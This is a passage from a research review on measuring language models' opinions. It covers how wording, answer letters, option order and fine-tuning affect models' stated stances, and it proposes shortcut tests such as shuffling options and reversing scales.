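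Small changes in a question's wording can reverse a model's answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They wrote ten versions of the opening question, replacing "What is your opinion" with phrases such as "What is your view". Across these versions, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 statements and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

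Models still change their answers when questions are reworded. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked each political question in three phrasings. Every model reversed its stance at least once, and a Mistral model did so in 11 cases.

### When the letter and the sentence disagree

A model's most probable option letter can differ from the option it names in writing. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six instruction-tuned models 414 opinion questions from Pew surveys, each in ten option orders. They recorded which option letter had the highest probability as the first token, then let the model write its answer and used a classifier to identify the option it chose. The classifier agreed with human labels 99% of the time. In one example, the most probable letter was C, but the model wrote "Sure!" and then chose A.

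The two readings disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and in 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explain much of the higher figure, because the smaller model declined to answer about half of the questions, but many mismatches occurred without a refusal. Sometimes the prompt caused them. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the larger model favored C as its first token about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter.

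The disagreement rate of over 60% comes from one small model that often refused. The models also saw the list of options before they wrote, so the comparison was not between a letter and free text.

In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tested eight ways of getting survey answers from a model. They used ten open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, which played American and German survey respondents. They presented the options with and without labels, in the original and the reversed order, and measured how well the answers agreed across these four versions using Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The table shows three of the eight methods by model size, in billions of parameters.

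| Model size | Most probable first token | The model can output only a valid option | The model writes freely, then classifies its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 32 to 70 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The larger models' generated answers were much more consistent than their first-token probabilities. Much of the instability in those probabilities therefore comes from how researchers read the answer. Ahnert and colleagues advise against the first-token method, but some fine-tuning studies, such as Skobelev and colleagues', use the same kind of probabilities to score their models. The values of 0.74 and 0.76 may be higher than they would be for a model's own opinions, because the prompts described the background of the people whose answers the models were predicting, and an American's vote is much easier to predict if you know that the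 person is a strong Republican.

### Taking the options away

Free-text answers are harder to compare with letter answers because many models avoid choosing a side. When Röttger and colleagues showed the Political Compass options without requiring a choice, four OpenAI models and Zephyr, a small open model, picked a listed option only once in 310 attempts. Most of the other replies the researchers examined stated that the model could not hold an opinion, and many gave arguments for both sides. Adding "You have to pick one of the four options" and stronger pressure, such as a threat that the user would lose their job, made GPT-3.5 choose in at least 80.6% of cases but had almost no effect on GPT-4.

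Next they removed the options and asked GPT-3.5 and the Mistral model to argue for a clear position, for instance in a blog post. For 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed in most of the multiple-choice versions but disagreed in most of the texts. The same happened with Mistral for 23 statements, and neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement.

Such a one-sided result suggests a general habit more than dozens of separate opinions. The models may tend to agree when given a scale, or to disagree when they write a text. Annotators read 200 of the texts and found disagreement with the statement in 158. The options always ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so a preference for later options could also have added to the agreement. GPT-3.5 was also inconsistent across texts, agreeing with 13 of the statements in one kind of text and disagreeing with them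 in another.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested whether five small models favored the same values in short and long answers to 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who takes advantage of your hospitality. In the short format, the model chose one of two actions. In the long format, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it considered most important. Preferences in the two formats correlated only weakly, though instruction tuning and similar training modestly strengthened the correlation. Part of the weak correlation may come from the measurement, because Nair and Wang inferred values from choices in one format and from the order of arguments in the other. But lists of 10 and 20 arguments also matched each other better than they matched lists of 5, so a model's written arguments don't provide one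 fixed set of values to compare with its letter choices.

In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber compared multiple choice, rating scales and free answers in three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. In one item, a girl finds a math class too easy while a boy fears failing it. When asked who is bad at math, Google's Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" from a list of options. On a rating scale, it strongly disagreed that the boy is bad at math, but without options it answered "The boy." Each multiple-choice question was asked with its options in several orders, so a preference for one position in the list probably doesn't explain the differences between formats.

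In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 4,600 social media posts by politicians from 23 countries. For each post, a model answered five multiple-choice prompts with "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "not sure", then wrote a reply to the politician and a comment on the post. The models' stances were not always consistent across the three kinds of answer, even though the multiple-choice options had no letter labels. Some of the disagreement may come from errors by the model that classified the replies and comments. In a check of 35 posts, it labeled 31 replies and 28 comments correctly.

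### Counting only the change

Because all these disagreements exist without opinion training, finding them in a fine-tuned model does not show that the training caused them. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared Phi-3-mini, prompted to play members of different groups, with OpinionGPT, which adds fine-tuned parameters to the same model. Reversing the response scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift was similar with and without fine-tuning, so the researchers attribute it to the underlying model.

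For example, researchers could train a model to favor the death penalty, then compare how often it does so in essays and in lettered answers, with the lettered results averaged over option orders.

| | Lettered answers in favor | Essays in favor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| After training, outcome 1 | 95% | 65% | 30 points |
| After training, outcome 2 | 95% | 40% | 55 points |

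In both outcomes, the trained model's answers favor the death penalty more often in letters than in essays. In the first, training moved both formats equally, so the gap was already there before training. In the second, training changed only the lettered answers. Agreement between the formats also has to be compared with the answers before training. If a model's answers favored the death penalty in 90% of both letters and essays before training, finding 90% in both afterwards does not show what it learned.

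The baseline also has to include answers that take no side. Suppose that before training 20% of the model's essays favor the death penalty, 10% oppose it and 70% do neither, and that afterwards the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Support has tripled only because the model takes a side more often. Of the essays that take a side, two thirds are in favor both before and after training.

Training on letters may also reduce the mismatch that Wang and colleagues measured between a model's first token and its written answer. The model learns to begin with a letter instead of "Sure!" or a refusal, which may make the two agree without changing its opinion. Researchers therefore need to ask the untrained and trained models the same questions, in the same orders and phrasings, and read the answers in the same way.

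Rephrasing the opening question made GPT-3.5 give contradictory answers to more than a third of the Political Compass statements. A few changed answers after opinion training are therefore weak evidence that the training had an effect. The change has to be larger than what rewording alone causes before training.

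## Does training on multiple choice remove these habits or add new ones?

Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions usually makes a model better at answering them, but it does not reliably remove a preference for certain letters. It can also improve lettered answers without changing answers in other formats. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions, where researchers can count right answers.

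Some of this carries over to opinions. An experimenter who trains a model to favor the death penalty has a target option for every item, as with a right answer, and can move that option from A to D to see whether the model follows it. But a model may know the answer to an exam question before fine-tuning, so training only has to teach it to choose the matching letter, while opinion training has to teach the answer too. Opinion training may also weaken a letter preference, because it makes one option a clear favorite. Results about accuracy are least useful for survey simulators, which have to reproduce a spread of answers.

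### Answering with a letter is a separate skill

To answer "B", a model has to choose an option and then connect its content with its label, an ability called symbol binding. In *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025) studied OLMo-1B, a small open base model that had barely acquired this ability. They scored the model by its most probable letter and, separately, by its most probable option text when the prompt didn't list the options. Then they fine-tuned it on 32,000 lettered examples, half science questions (SciQ) and half questions about everyday situations (SWAG), and scored its letters again. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

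| Test | Letters, before | Option text, before | Letters, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyColors, 4 options | 31 | 97 | 100 |
| CopyColors, 10 options | 9 | 97 | 85 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 25 | 46 | 58 |
| CommonsenseQA | 21 | 34 | 49 |
| PIQA (everyday physics, 2 options) | 52 | 73 | 62 |

CopyColors is an artificial test meant to isolate the ability to follow the format. Before fine-tuning, the model almost always preferred the right text but did little better than chance at choosing the right letter. The training included none of the tests in the table, so the model had learned something general about lettered questions.

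Practice with answer letters does not explain all of the gain. A model trained only on SciQ got 58% on ARC-Easy, while one trained only on SWAG got 35%, although both were trained on questions with four lettered options. The SWAG model also scored 15% on CopyColors with ten options, compared with 99% for the SciQ model, so the ability to choose among four lettered options may not carry over to longer lists.

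This matters for opinions because a score based on answer letters can change without any training on opinions. Suppose a small model opposes the death penalty in 80% of its sentences but picks each of two answer letters equally often because it can't connect them with the options. Training it on lettered science questions might make its letters match its sentences, and its measured opposition would rise from 50% to 80%. Current chat models mostly have this skill already, so the problem mainly concerns small models and base models.

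### A letter preference can survive training

In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two Llama 2 models on exam questions, with only the option letter as the target. They used about 100,000 questions from MMLU's training set and, in separate runs, about 9,000 from CommonsenseQA, which has five options. They then moved all the right answers in the test set to A, then to B, and so on, following Zheng and colleagues. The table shows MMLU accuracy in percent. Its last column is the average size of the change in accuracy from the original order, in percentage points.

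| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.6 | 65.7 | 45.6 | 58.4 | 47.8 | 7.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.2 | 54.8 | 64.6 | 56.3 | 61.5 | 3.8 |

On CommonsenseQA, the average change was only 1.3 points for the smaller model and 2.8 for the larger. So the larger model had more selection bias than the smaller one on this data set, but less on the other.

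Xue and colleagues suspect that uneven answer letters in the training data explain the preference. In CommonsenseQA, each letter has between 19.4% and 20.4% of the right answers, whereas in MMLU the shares run from 22.2% for A to 26.9% for C. This can't be the whole explanation, because A was the rarest answer in the MMLU training set, yet the smaller model did best when the right answer was at A. The imbalance is also small. A label-only rule that matched the MMLU shares would have a loss only 0.0025 nats lower than guessing evenly, compared with 0.45 nats lower in the hypothetical set with 70 of 100 targets under A. Difficulty may matter more, since the models got about 80% right on CommonsenseQA and under 60% on MMLU, which left more uncertain questions where a letter preference could affect the answer. The experiment compares only fine-tuned models, so it shows that a preference remained,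 but not whether training had strengthened or weakened it.

Their other measure needs no right answers, so researchers could use it unchanged on opinion questions. It is the share of all possible option orders in which the model picks its most frequent choice, identified by content rather than by letter. A question with four options has 24 orders. In their worked example, about whether two characters acted wrongly, the model chose one option in 11 orders, another in 8 and a third in 5, for an agreement of 46%. Agreement on MMLU averaged 79% for the smaller model and 81% for the larger, so on average about five of the 24 orders led to a different answer. Both models reached about 93% on CommonsenseQA.

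Xue and colleagues attribute the bias to weak symbol binding. In 11 of 12 comparisons between two versions of a model, the version with higher agreement had less bias. But the two measures overlap, because a model that follows letters inevitably changes its choice of content when the order changes. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about the cause.

To strengthen the binding, they put the option's text after its letter in the target, so that the loss covered both. When this gave mixed results, they gave the letter more weight. In a final version, they continued training with negative examples, which paired a wrong option's text with a random letter, and pushed the probability of these pairs below a threshold. The table shows the average change in accuracy when the right answers move, so lower is better.

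| Training target | MMLU, 7B | MMLU, 13B | CommonsenseQA, 7B | CommonsenseQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Letter and text | 4.7 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Letter and text, more weight on the letter | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| With negative examples | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Adding the text alone helped the smaller model on MMLU but made the larger one worse, and the larger model's favored letter switched from B to D. One likely reason is that the correct letter comes before the text in the target, so the model can predict the text by copying whatever is next to that letter in the list, and it learns to copy an option more than to choose one.

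The negative examples worked best overall and also raised accuracy on MMLU slightly, to 55.0% and 60.0%. But they did not clearly beat the simpler method of adding a shuffled copy of each MMLU example, which reduced the smaller model's overall bias to the same 2.7 points, with an accuracy of 54.3%. Shuffling did better on science subjects and worse on the humanities.

General instruction tuning may also add a position preference. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Exploiting Primacy Effect To Improve Large Language Models*, compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The models had to match requests such as "I need a new PIN" to one of 54 to 150 labels, with the right label placed at different positions in the list. They report a stronger preference for early labels in every tuned version, but the accuracy results on the longest list are mixed. Putting the right label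 first raised accuracy by 16 points in the base version of Llama 3 8B and by 26 in the tuned one, but in Llama 2 13B the gain fell from 38 points to 16 after tuning. Instruction tuning also differs from training on lettered answers, and few opinion questions have 150 options, so these results are at most a hint of what opinion training might do.

### Better letters without better answers elsewhere

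Even when training removes a letter preference, the improvement may not carry over to other question formats. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 exam questions as multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three phrasings of each. They fine-tuned GLM4-9B, an open model, on different mixtures of these formats and tested it on other questions. The table shows the percentage solved, counting a question as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the three phrasings right.

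| Test format | Before | Trained on multiple choice only | 30% of questions in all formats | All questions in all formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 47.7 | 53.2 | 51.6 | 52.7 |
| True/false | 62.6 | 63.5 | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Fill in the blank | 24.8 | 22.6 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Open question | 26.6 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 34.2 |
| **Solved in all four** | **12.1** | **12.1** | **17.0** | **19.6** |

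The two middle training sets had the same number of examples, so extra training does not explain the difference. In the 30% set, the researchers rewrote randomly chosen questions and left the rest as multiple choice. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The share of questions it solved in all four formats rose from 6.7% to 6.8% after training on multiple choice only, and to 13.4% after training on every question in all formats.

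Liu and colleagues kept the right answers roughly balanced across option positions, so a learned preference for certain letters is unlikely to explain a gain that appears only in multiple choice. Such a gain is the closest counterpart on exams to a stance that a model expresses only in one format.

The comparison may exaggerate the problem for opinions. On an open exam question, the model must recall a fact that it would only have to recognize in a multiple-choice list. Training on answer letters won't teach the model a fact it doesn't know, but any capable model can write a paragraph for or against the death penalty.

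Mixed training may have improved the model at each format separately, since the model practiced open questions and was then tested on new open questions. Its better results therefore don't show that an answer learned in one format carried over to another. Similarly, if a developer trained a model on answer letters, ratings and essays that all favor the death penalty, the model might express that view in all three formats, but its essays would no longer show whether training on letters affects untrained formats.

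### Good scores without the question

Training can also teach a model to use cues in the options. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3-4B model that beat chance on exam items it had not trained on, without seeing the questions. They trained it on each benchmark's own training set where there was one, and otherwise trained it on half of the test and scored it on the other half.

Removing one cue that gives away the answer may leave others. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, earlier researchers had shown that picking the odd one out often gave the right answer. A revised version offered only two options, and the fine-tuned model still got 83% right without the question. Among the MMLU-Pro items the model got right, Chandak and colleagues found one where the right option was much longer than the others, and another where it was the only number without a unit. On a copy of MMLU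 with questions and options written by a language model, accuracy without the question was 61%, compared with 39% on the original.

These scores measure how much the options alone reveal about the answer. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that also sees the question may not rely on the same cues. They tried DeBERTa, a small older model, which did about as well as Qwen3-4B on three tests with two or four options. With ten options, its training loss did not fall, which they attribute to the model failing to connect so many options with their labels. A cue in the text is useful only if the model can find the matching letter. Better symbol binding may therefore make surface cues easier to use, though it should weaken a letter preference.

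An experimenter can apply this method to an opinion training set before using it. If the options are always "agree" and "disagree", a model that sees only the options learns nothing about the topic. If it still reaches 60% on new items from the same set, the targets are unbalanced, and a model that sees the whole item could exploit that too. The check is less informative when the options are complete statements that express a stance by themselves.

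### Arranging the training data against shortcuts

Each change to a training set blocks particular rules and leaves others available.

| Change | Rules it defeats | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Spread the targets evenly over the letters within each topic, keeping the letters in order | fixed label; fixed position; topic word to letter | length or wording of the target option |
| Reverse half of the statements, and the scale in half of each kind | always agree; always answer 5 | cues such as "not"; preference for end points |
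| Vary the labels and scale lengths | preference for one symbol, such as A or 5 | first or last position; always agree |
| Use only the option's text as the target | fixed label | fixed position; length or wording |
| Add other answer formats | rules that need a list or a scale | a stance that appears only in the trained formats |

Shuffling the options is the best-supported way to reduce these habits. Besides adding shuffled copies, Xue and colleagues drew a training set of the same size at random from all possible arrangements of the questions, and found much less bias. In an MIT thesis, *Investigating Fine-Tuning of Language Models for Multiple-Choice Questions*, Wang (2024) found that balancing the training data and enlarging it both raised accuracy. Accuracy was highest when the training and test data had the same distribution. This calls for caution, because if both sets favor the same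 answer letters, a model can gain accuracy by learning which letters are common.

Random shuffling works well for 100,000 questions but less well for small opinion sets. If a topic has ten items with four options each, there is a 31% chance that one letter will be the target for at least half of them. Assigning the letters evenly within each topic is safer. Showing every order would take 24 copies of a four-option item, but rotating the list takes four and puts each option under each letter once.

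Researchers can also train for consistency directly. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, presented each question with its options in many orders and used a loss that penalizes changes in the probability the model gives an option's content when the order changes. This requires no right answers, so it could work on opinion questions. Across three small models and four exam data sets, their measure of these changes fell by 58% on average, and reversing the options changed the answer about half as often as before. The effect also held on data sets left out of training. But the gap between how often the models chose each letter and how often that letter was correct grew by 93% on average, on the measure they used.

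A model could satisfy this loss by giving every option the same probability in every order. To prevent that, Guda and colleagues added a term that rewards confident answers. This does little harm on exams, but on a question that divides people, such as the Pew question on education spending, it would push a survey simulator toward a single answer.

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for choosing the same answer, by content, across reordered versions of a question. This reduced selection bias in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. *Order Independence with Finetuning* instead removes information about the options' order from the input and fine-tunes the model to handle this unusual format. The model then can't favor an option for its position,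 though it could still prefer a particular letter if the options are lettered.

The case for **reverse keying** rests mostly on the logic of the items and on experience with human surveys. Liu and colleagues balanced the true and false statements in their data but did not train a model on unbalanced data for comparison, so their results do not show how much the balancing helped. An opinion experiment could measure this by training one model on statements that all support the death penalty and another on the same number of statements, half supporting it and half opposing it.

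**Varying the labels** has indirect support. Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, found that replacing A to D with other symbols changed accuracy by about 10 points on average, without any fine-tuning. The largest gap was in Mistral 7B, which got 80.4% on a set of middle-school reading questions with A to D and 54.5% with the Roman numerals i to iv. For Llama 2 70B, the gap on the same questions was under 4 points. A model trained only on A to D may therefore fail with unfamiliar labels even if it has learned to follow the content. Mixing letters, digits and other symbols in training should help, but Yang and colleagues did not test that.

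The labels also have to vary independently of the target answer's position. If the target is always first, a model can pick the first option whether its label is A, 1 or i. Similarly, mixing rating scales that end at 5, 7 and 10 stops a preference for the number 5 from working, but the model can still choose the highest number every time.

**Training on the option's text** removes the letter from the target only if the text replaces it. The mixed results from Xue and colleagues came from targets that gave the letter and then the text, so they do not show how well text alone would work. A model trained on text alone could still copy the first option in every list, so the options also need shuffling. Neither shuffling nor training on text hides the target option's length or tone, so the writer has to match these across the options.

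**Adding other formats** is the only one of these changes that rewards a model for expressing the stance outside a list or scale. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the added formats need not cover every item. Rewriting 30% of the questions achieved about two thirds of the increase from 12.1% to 19.6% in the share of questions solved in all four formats. Choosing the questions on which the model's answers differed most between formats achieved about three quarters of it. For opinions, the added examples could be short paragraphs that argue for the target stance, some without any question about agreement.

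## Which tests separate a shortcut from a stance?

A useful test changes one thing about an item, such as the letter in front of an option, so that a shortcut and a stance lead to different answers. Each test exposes some shortcuts and misses others, so experimenters need several. Only answers written without options or a scale can show whether a stance is general or limited to those formats.

### What each rule predicts

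Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to favor the death penalty on items of the form "A) favor, B) oppose", where the target is always A. The table shows how the model would answer after learning each rule. "For" and "against" refer to the death penalty, and "as before" means as it did before training. The new wording avoids the phrase "death penalty" and changes the length and style of the options.

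| Rule learned | Options swapped under A and B | Letters swapped, options in place | Order reversed, options keep their letters | New wording | No question, random words as options | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label A | against | against | for | for | picks A | as before |
| First position | against | for | against | for | picks the first | as before |
| Topic word to A | against | against | for | as before | as before | as before |
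| Surface feature, such as length | for | for | for | as before | picks the option with the feature | as before |
| Memorized option text | for | for | for | as before | as before | as before |
| Format-bound stance | for | for | for | for | as before | as before |
| General stance | for | for | for | for | as before | for |

The next table does the same for ratings. The training items are statements such as "The death penalty is a just punishment for murder", and the target is always 5, which means "strongly agree". A model following the end-point rule (always choose 1 or 5) could pick either end.

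| Rule learned | 5 means "strongly disagree" | Numbers listed from 5 to 1 | Scale from 1 to 7 | New wording | Statement says "unjust" | No statement | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 5 | against | for | weakly for | for | against | 5 | as before |
| Last position | against | against | for | for | against | last | as before |
| Always agree | for | for | for | for | against | agrees | as before |
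| Topic word to 5 | against | for | weakly for | as before | against | as before | as before |
| End points | either end | either end | 1 or 7 | either end | either end | either end | as before |
| Format-bound stance | for | for | for | for | for | as before | as before |
| General stance | for | for | for | for | for | as before | for |

These predictions assume that a model follows only one rule. A real model may combine several, so experimenters should compare probabilities or shares of answers rather than look for a single reversal.

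Neither table covers the rule of continuing a pattern in earlier answers, which researchers can exclude by asking each question in a new conversation. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) presents a free toolkit for giving questionnaires to language models. It can ask questions in separate conversations, one after another in the same conversation, or all at once. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B answered as American survey respondents rating their feelings toward social groups. Its answers were about 8% closer to those of real subgroups when it got all the questions at once than when it got them separately. Earlier questions and answers can therefore influence a model that has had no opinion training, which is useful for simulating a survey but makes a shortcut test harder to interpret.

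### Shuffling the options and averaging over orders

The simplest test shows the same options in different orders. Zheng and colleagues give the formula for the order-averaged probability of an option o:

P̄(o) = (1/N) Σ P(label of o in order i | question, order i)

The sum runs over the N orders the experimenter uses. With two options, the formula becomes P̄(favor) = ½ [P(A) when A is "favor" + P(B) when B is "favor"].

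If a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.9 regardless of which answer it labels, "favor" gets 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, for an average of 0.5. Any other preference for A gives the same average, because ½ [p + (1 − p)] is always 0.5. With n options, a pure label preference gives each option an average of 1/n across all orders. A stance doesn't cancel out, because the probability follows the answer's content when the order changes.

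| Model | P(favor) when it is A | P(favor) when it is B | Order average | Excess choice of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure label preference | 90% | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Stance only | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Both, with odds of 4 to 1 each | 94% | 50% | 72% | 22 points |

The last column uses a measure from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who average the probability of the letter A over all answer orders and subtract 1/n, where n is the number of options. This excess separates a model with no opinion from one with a strong label preference, which the order average cannot do because it is 50% for both. Calculating the excess for each topic also helps to find rules that link a topic to a letter. If it is 40 points on death penalty items and zero on gun control items, the model has not learned a general preference for A.

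The third row shows a weakness of averaging. Content alone gives "favor" odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, but the average across the two orders is only 72% because the label preference pulls it toward 50%. If later training removed only the label preference, the average would rise to 80% and look like a stronger opinion. The geometric mean of the odds avoids this problem when the content and label effects multiply. The odds for "favor" are 16 in the first order and 1 in the second, and the square root of their product is 4, which matches the odds from content alone.

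Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used every possible order for questions with up to six options and at most 5,000 orders for longer lists, but no more than 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. Rotating the list takes fewer orders. Zheng and colleagues' PriDe method needs even less computation, because it estimates a model's label preference from about 5% of the questions and then corrects the answers to the rest. PriDe is risky after opinion training, because a model that has learned different letters for different topics has no single preference to correct.

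Averages of label probabilities also mislead when the labels have little probability in total. Suppose the untrained model gives A 2% and B 1%, and the other 97% goes to words such as "I" or "As", which could begin a sentence or a refusal. Rescaling the label probabilities to sum to 100% gives 67% for A and 33% for B, although the model would rarely answer with either letter. If training then raises A to 90% and B to 9%, the rescaled score for A rises from 67% to 91%, but it doesn't show the larger change from sentences to letters. Reporting the total probability of the labels before and after training reveals that change. With closed models, this total may be only an estimate. OpenAI's API gave Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues only the five most probable tokens, so they had to fill in values for missing labels.

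### Separating the letter from the position

Swapping the options leaves A in first place, so it can't separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position. Telling them apart takes a two-by-two design that varies the letter and the position of "favor" independently. In the invented example below, the model has a factor of 2 for content, 3 for the letter A and 1.5 for the first position. Each factor multiplies the odds of "favor" when it supports that option and divides them when it supports the other.

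| Display | Change from the first row | Odds of "favor" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A) favor, B) oppose | none | 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9 | 90% |
| B) favor, A) oppose | letters | 2 ÷ 3 × 1.5 = 1 | 50% |
| B) oppose, A) favor | positions | 2 × 3 ÷ 1.5 = 4 | 80% |
| A) oppose, B) favor | both | 2 ÷ 3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.44 | 31% |

An experimenter sees only the probabilities but can calculate the factors from them. The odds multiply to 36 in the two rows where "favor" is A and to 0.44 in the other two. Dividing the first product by the second gives 81, whose fourth root is the letter factor, 3. Doing the same with the rows where "favor" comes first and the rows where it comes last gives the position factor, 1.5. The product of all four odds is 16, and its fourth root is the content factor, 2.

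*Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared the original display with each of the other three on six sets of questions, counting how often a model switched to an option with different content. The clearest results come from Winogrande, a reasoning test with two options per question. The table shows the percentage of changed answers.

| Model | Letters swapped | Positions swapped | Both swapped |
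|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 4.3 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 88.7 | 3.8 | 99.6 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 96.3 | 20.1 | 100.0 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 23.9 | 10.3 | 34.6 |

The smallest model behaved almost exactly as a position rule predicts, and the 13-billion-parameter model almost exactly as a label rule predicts. If Wei and colleagues had only swapped the options while keeping the letters in place, the three Llama models would have looked the same. The pattern is so clear because these models are old and barely followed the content on this test.

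Listing B before A is unusual and may confuse a model that would otherwise follow the content. The second and third displays both use this order, so it can affect both comparisons. In the example, the first and last odds multiply to 4, as do the middle two. If the two products differed, the unusual letter order would itself have changed how strongly the model followed the content.

Replacing A and B with new symbols, such as X and Y, also stops a preference for the letter A from affecting the answer, but unfamiliar labels can make a model with a stance fail the test too.

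### Reversing and resizing a rating scale

Researchers reverse a five-point scale by making 1 mean "strongly agree" and 5 "strongly disagree", then subtracting each answer from 6 to convert it back. A model that always answers 5 scores 5 on the normal scale and, after conversion, 1 on the reversed one. Its average is 3, the same as that of a model that is neutral on both, so the separate scores are as important as the average.

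*Beyond Marginal Distributions* reversed the scale for half of the answers to each question, then converted those answers back to the original scale. The original order gave higher values in every subgroup, which fits a preference for later options. This balancing makes the average fairer, but it does not show whether the model prefers the number 5 or the last position. QSTN's standard reversal has the same limitation because it turns "1: Very important" to "5: Not important" into "1: Not important" to "5: Very important", which leaves the number 5 last. Listing the numbers from 5 down to 1, while keeping their meanings, separates the two preferences.

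Changing the number of scale points tests for a preference for one number. On a scale from 1 to 7, a model that has learned "answer 5" gives a mild answer, while one that has learned to pick the top gives 7. A strong stance also leads to 7, so this test can't distinguish it from a preference for the top. On a four-point scale, 5 is not a valid answer, so if the trained model still gives the token 5 a high probability, that is direct evidence of the shortcut. The experimenter will miss this evidence if the analysis includes only the valid numbers.

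Changing the rating scale can also shift the score of a respondent whose opinion stays the same. Researchers usually convert a rating r on a scale from 1 to k into a score from 0 to 1 with the formula (r − 1)/(k − 1). A 4 on a five-point scale becomes 0.75, but the nearest choices on a seven-point scale, 5 and 6, become 0.67 and 0.83, so the score has to change. Someone who chose the middle of a five-point scale (0.5) has to move further on a four-point scale, to either 0.33 or 0.67. Only shifts larger than these unavoidable ones count as evidence of a shortcut.

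Kreutner and colleagues summarize earlier experiments that used several of these tests on nine older models that had no opinion training. The table gives the percentage of responses that stayed fully robust under each change.

| Model | Options reversed | Even number of scale points | Question paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 60 | 66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69 | 55 | 55 |

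Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when that option was listed last as when it was listed first. The QSTN toolkit makes it practical to repeat such tests before and after fine-tuning. In its *Tutorial 1*, one function sets the number of scale points, the type of label, the starting number, and whether the options appear in reversed or random order.

### New wordings and negated statements

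A paraphrase tests whether a model has memorized an item or learned a surface feature of its text. To also test for a topic-word rule, the paraphrase has to avoid the topic word, for example by asking about "executing people convicted of murder". A model with either kind of stance should still be in favor.

A paraphrase can change the question, which makes the test harder to interpret. "Executing people" sounds harsher than "the death penalty", and some human supporters might hesitate over it. If the model is 10 points less favorable under the new wording before fine-tuning, the same gap after fine-tuning is not evidence against a stance. Using several paraphrases of each item also keeps any one wording from deciding the result.

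Negated statements expose a model that agrees with everything, because it will agree with both a statement and its negation. Like a training set, the test needs both "not just" and "unjust", so that the word "not" alone doesn't predict the answer.

A model can also fail because it misreads the negation. If it favors the death penalty but overlooks the "not" in "The death penalty is not just", it agrees with the statement and looks as if it agrees with everything. Researchers can check this by asking whether a supporter of the death penalty would agree with the statement, which tests comprehension without asking for the model's own view. They should ask both the trained and the untrained model and drop any item that either one misunderstands. They should also vary the order of the options so that a preference for "yes" or for A doesn't distort the results.

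The order of the answers matters in these tests too. Tjuatja and colleagues always suggested the first option in their leading questions, so they could simply count how often a model chose "a". But this count can't distinguish a model that follows the suggestion from one that prefers the first option. Suggesting the second option in half of the questions would separate the two.

### Questions without content

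Another way to find a label or position preference is to remove everything that a model could have an opinion about. *SCOPE* does this with a null prompt that reads "You must choose one. If you had to pick, which would it be?" and lists randomly generated letters as the options. It repeats such prompts thousands of times and records how often the model chooses each position. Since no option is better than another, consistently choosing one position shows a preference for the position itself.

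*SCOPE* then uses these frequencies to decide where to put the right answers on an exam. If the model chooses position i with probability pᵢ, the right answer goes there with probability proportional to 1/pᵢ. A model that guessed purely by position would then be right with probability n/Σ(1/pᵢ), where n is the number of positions. This is never more than 1/n. For example, if the model chose the four positions with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it would be right 13% of the time.

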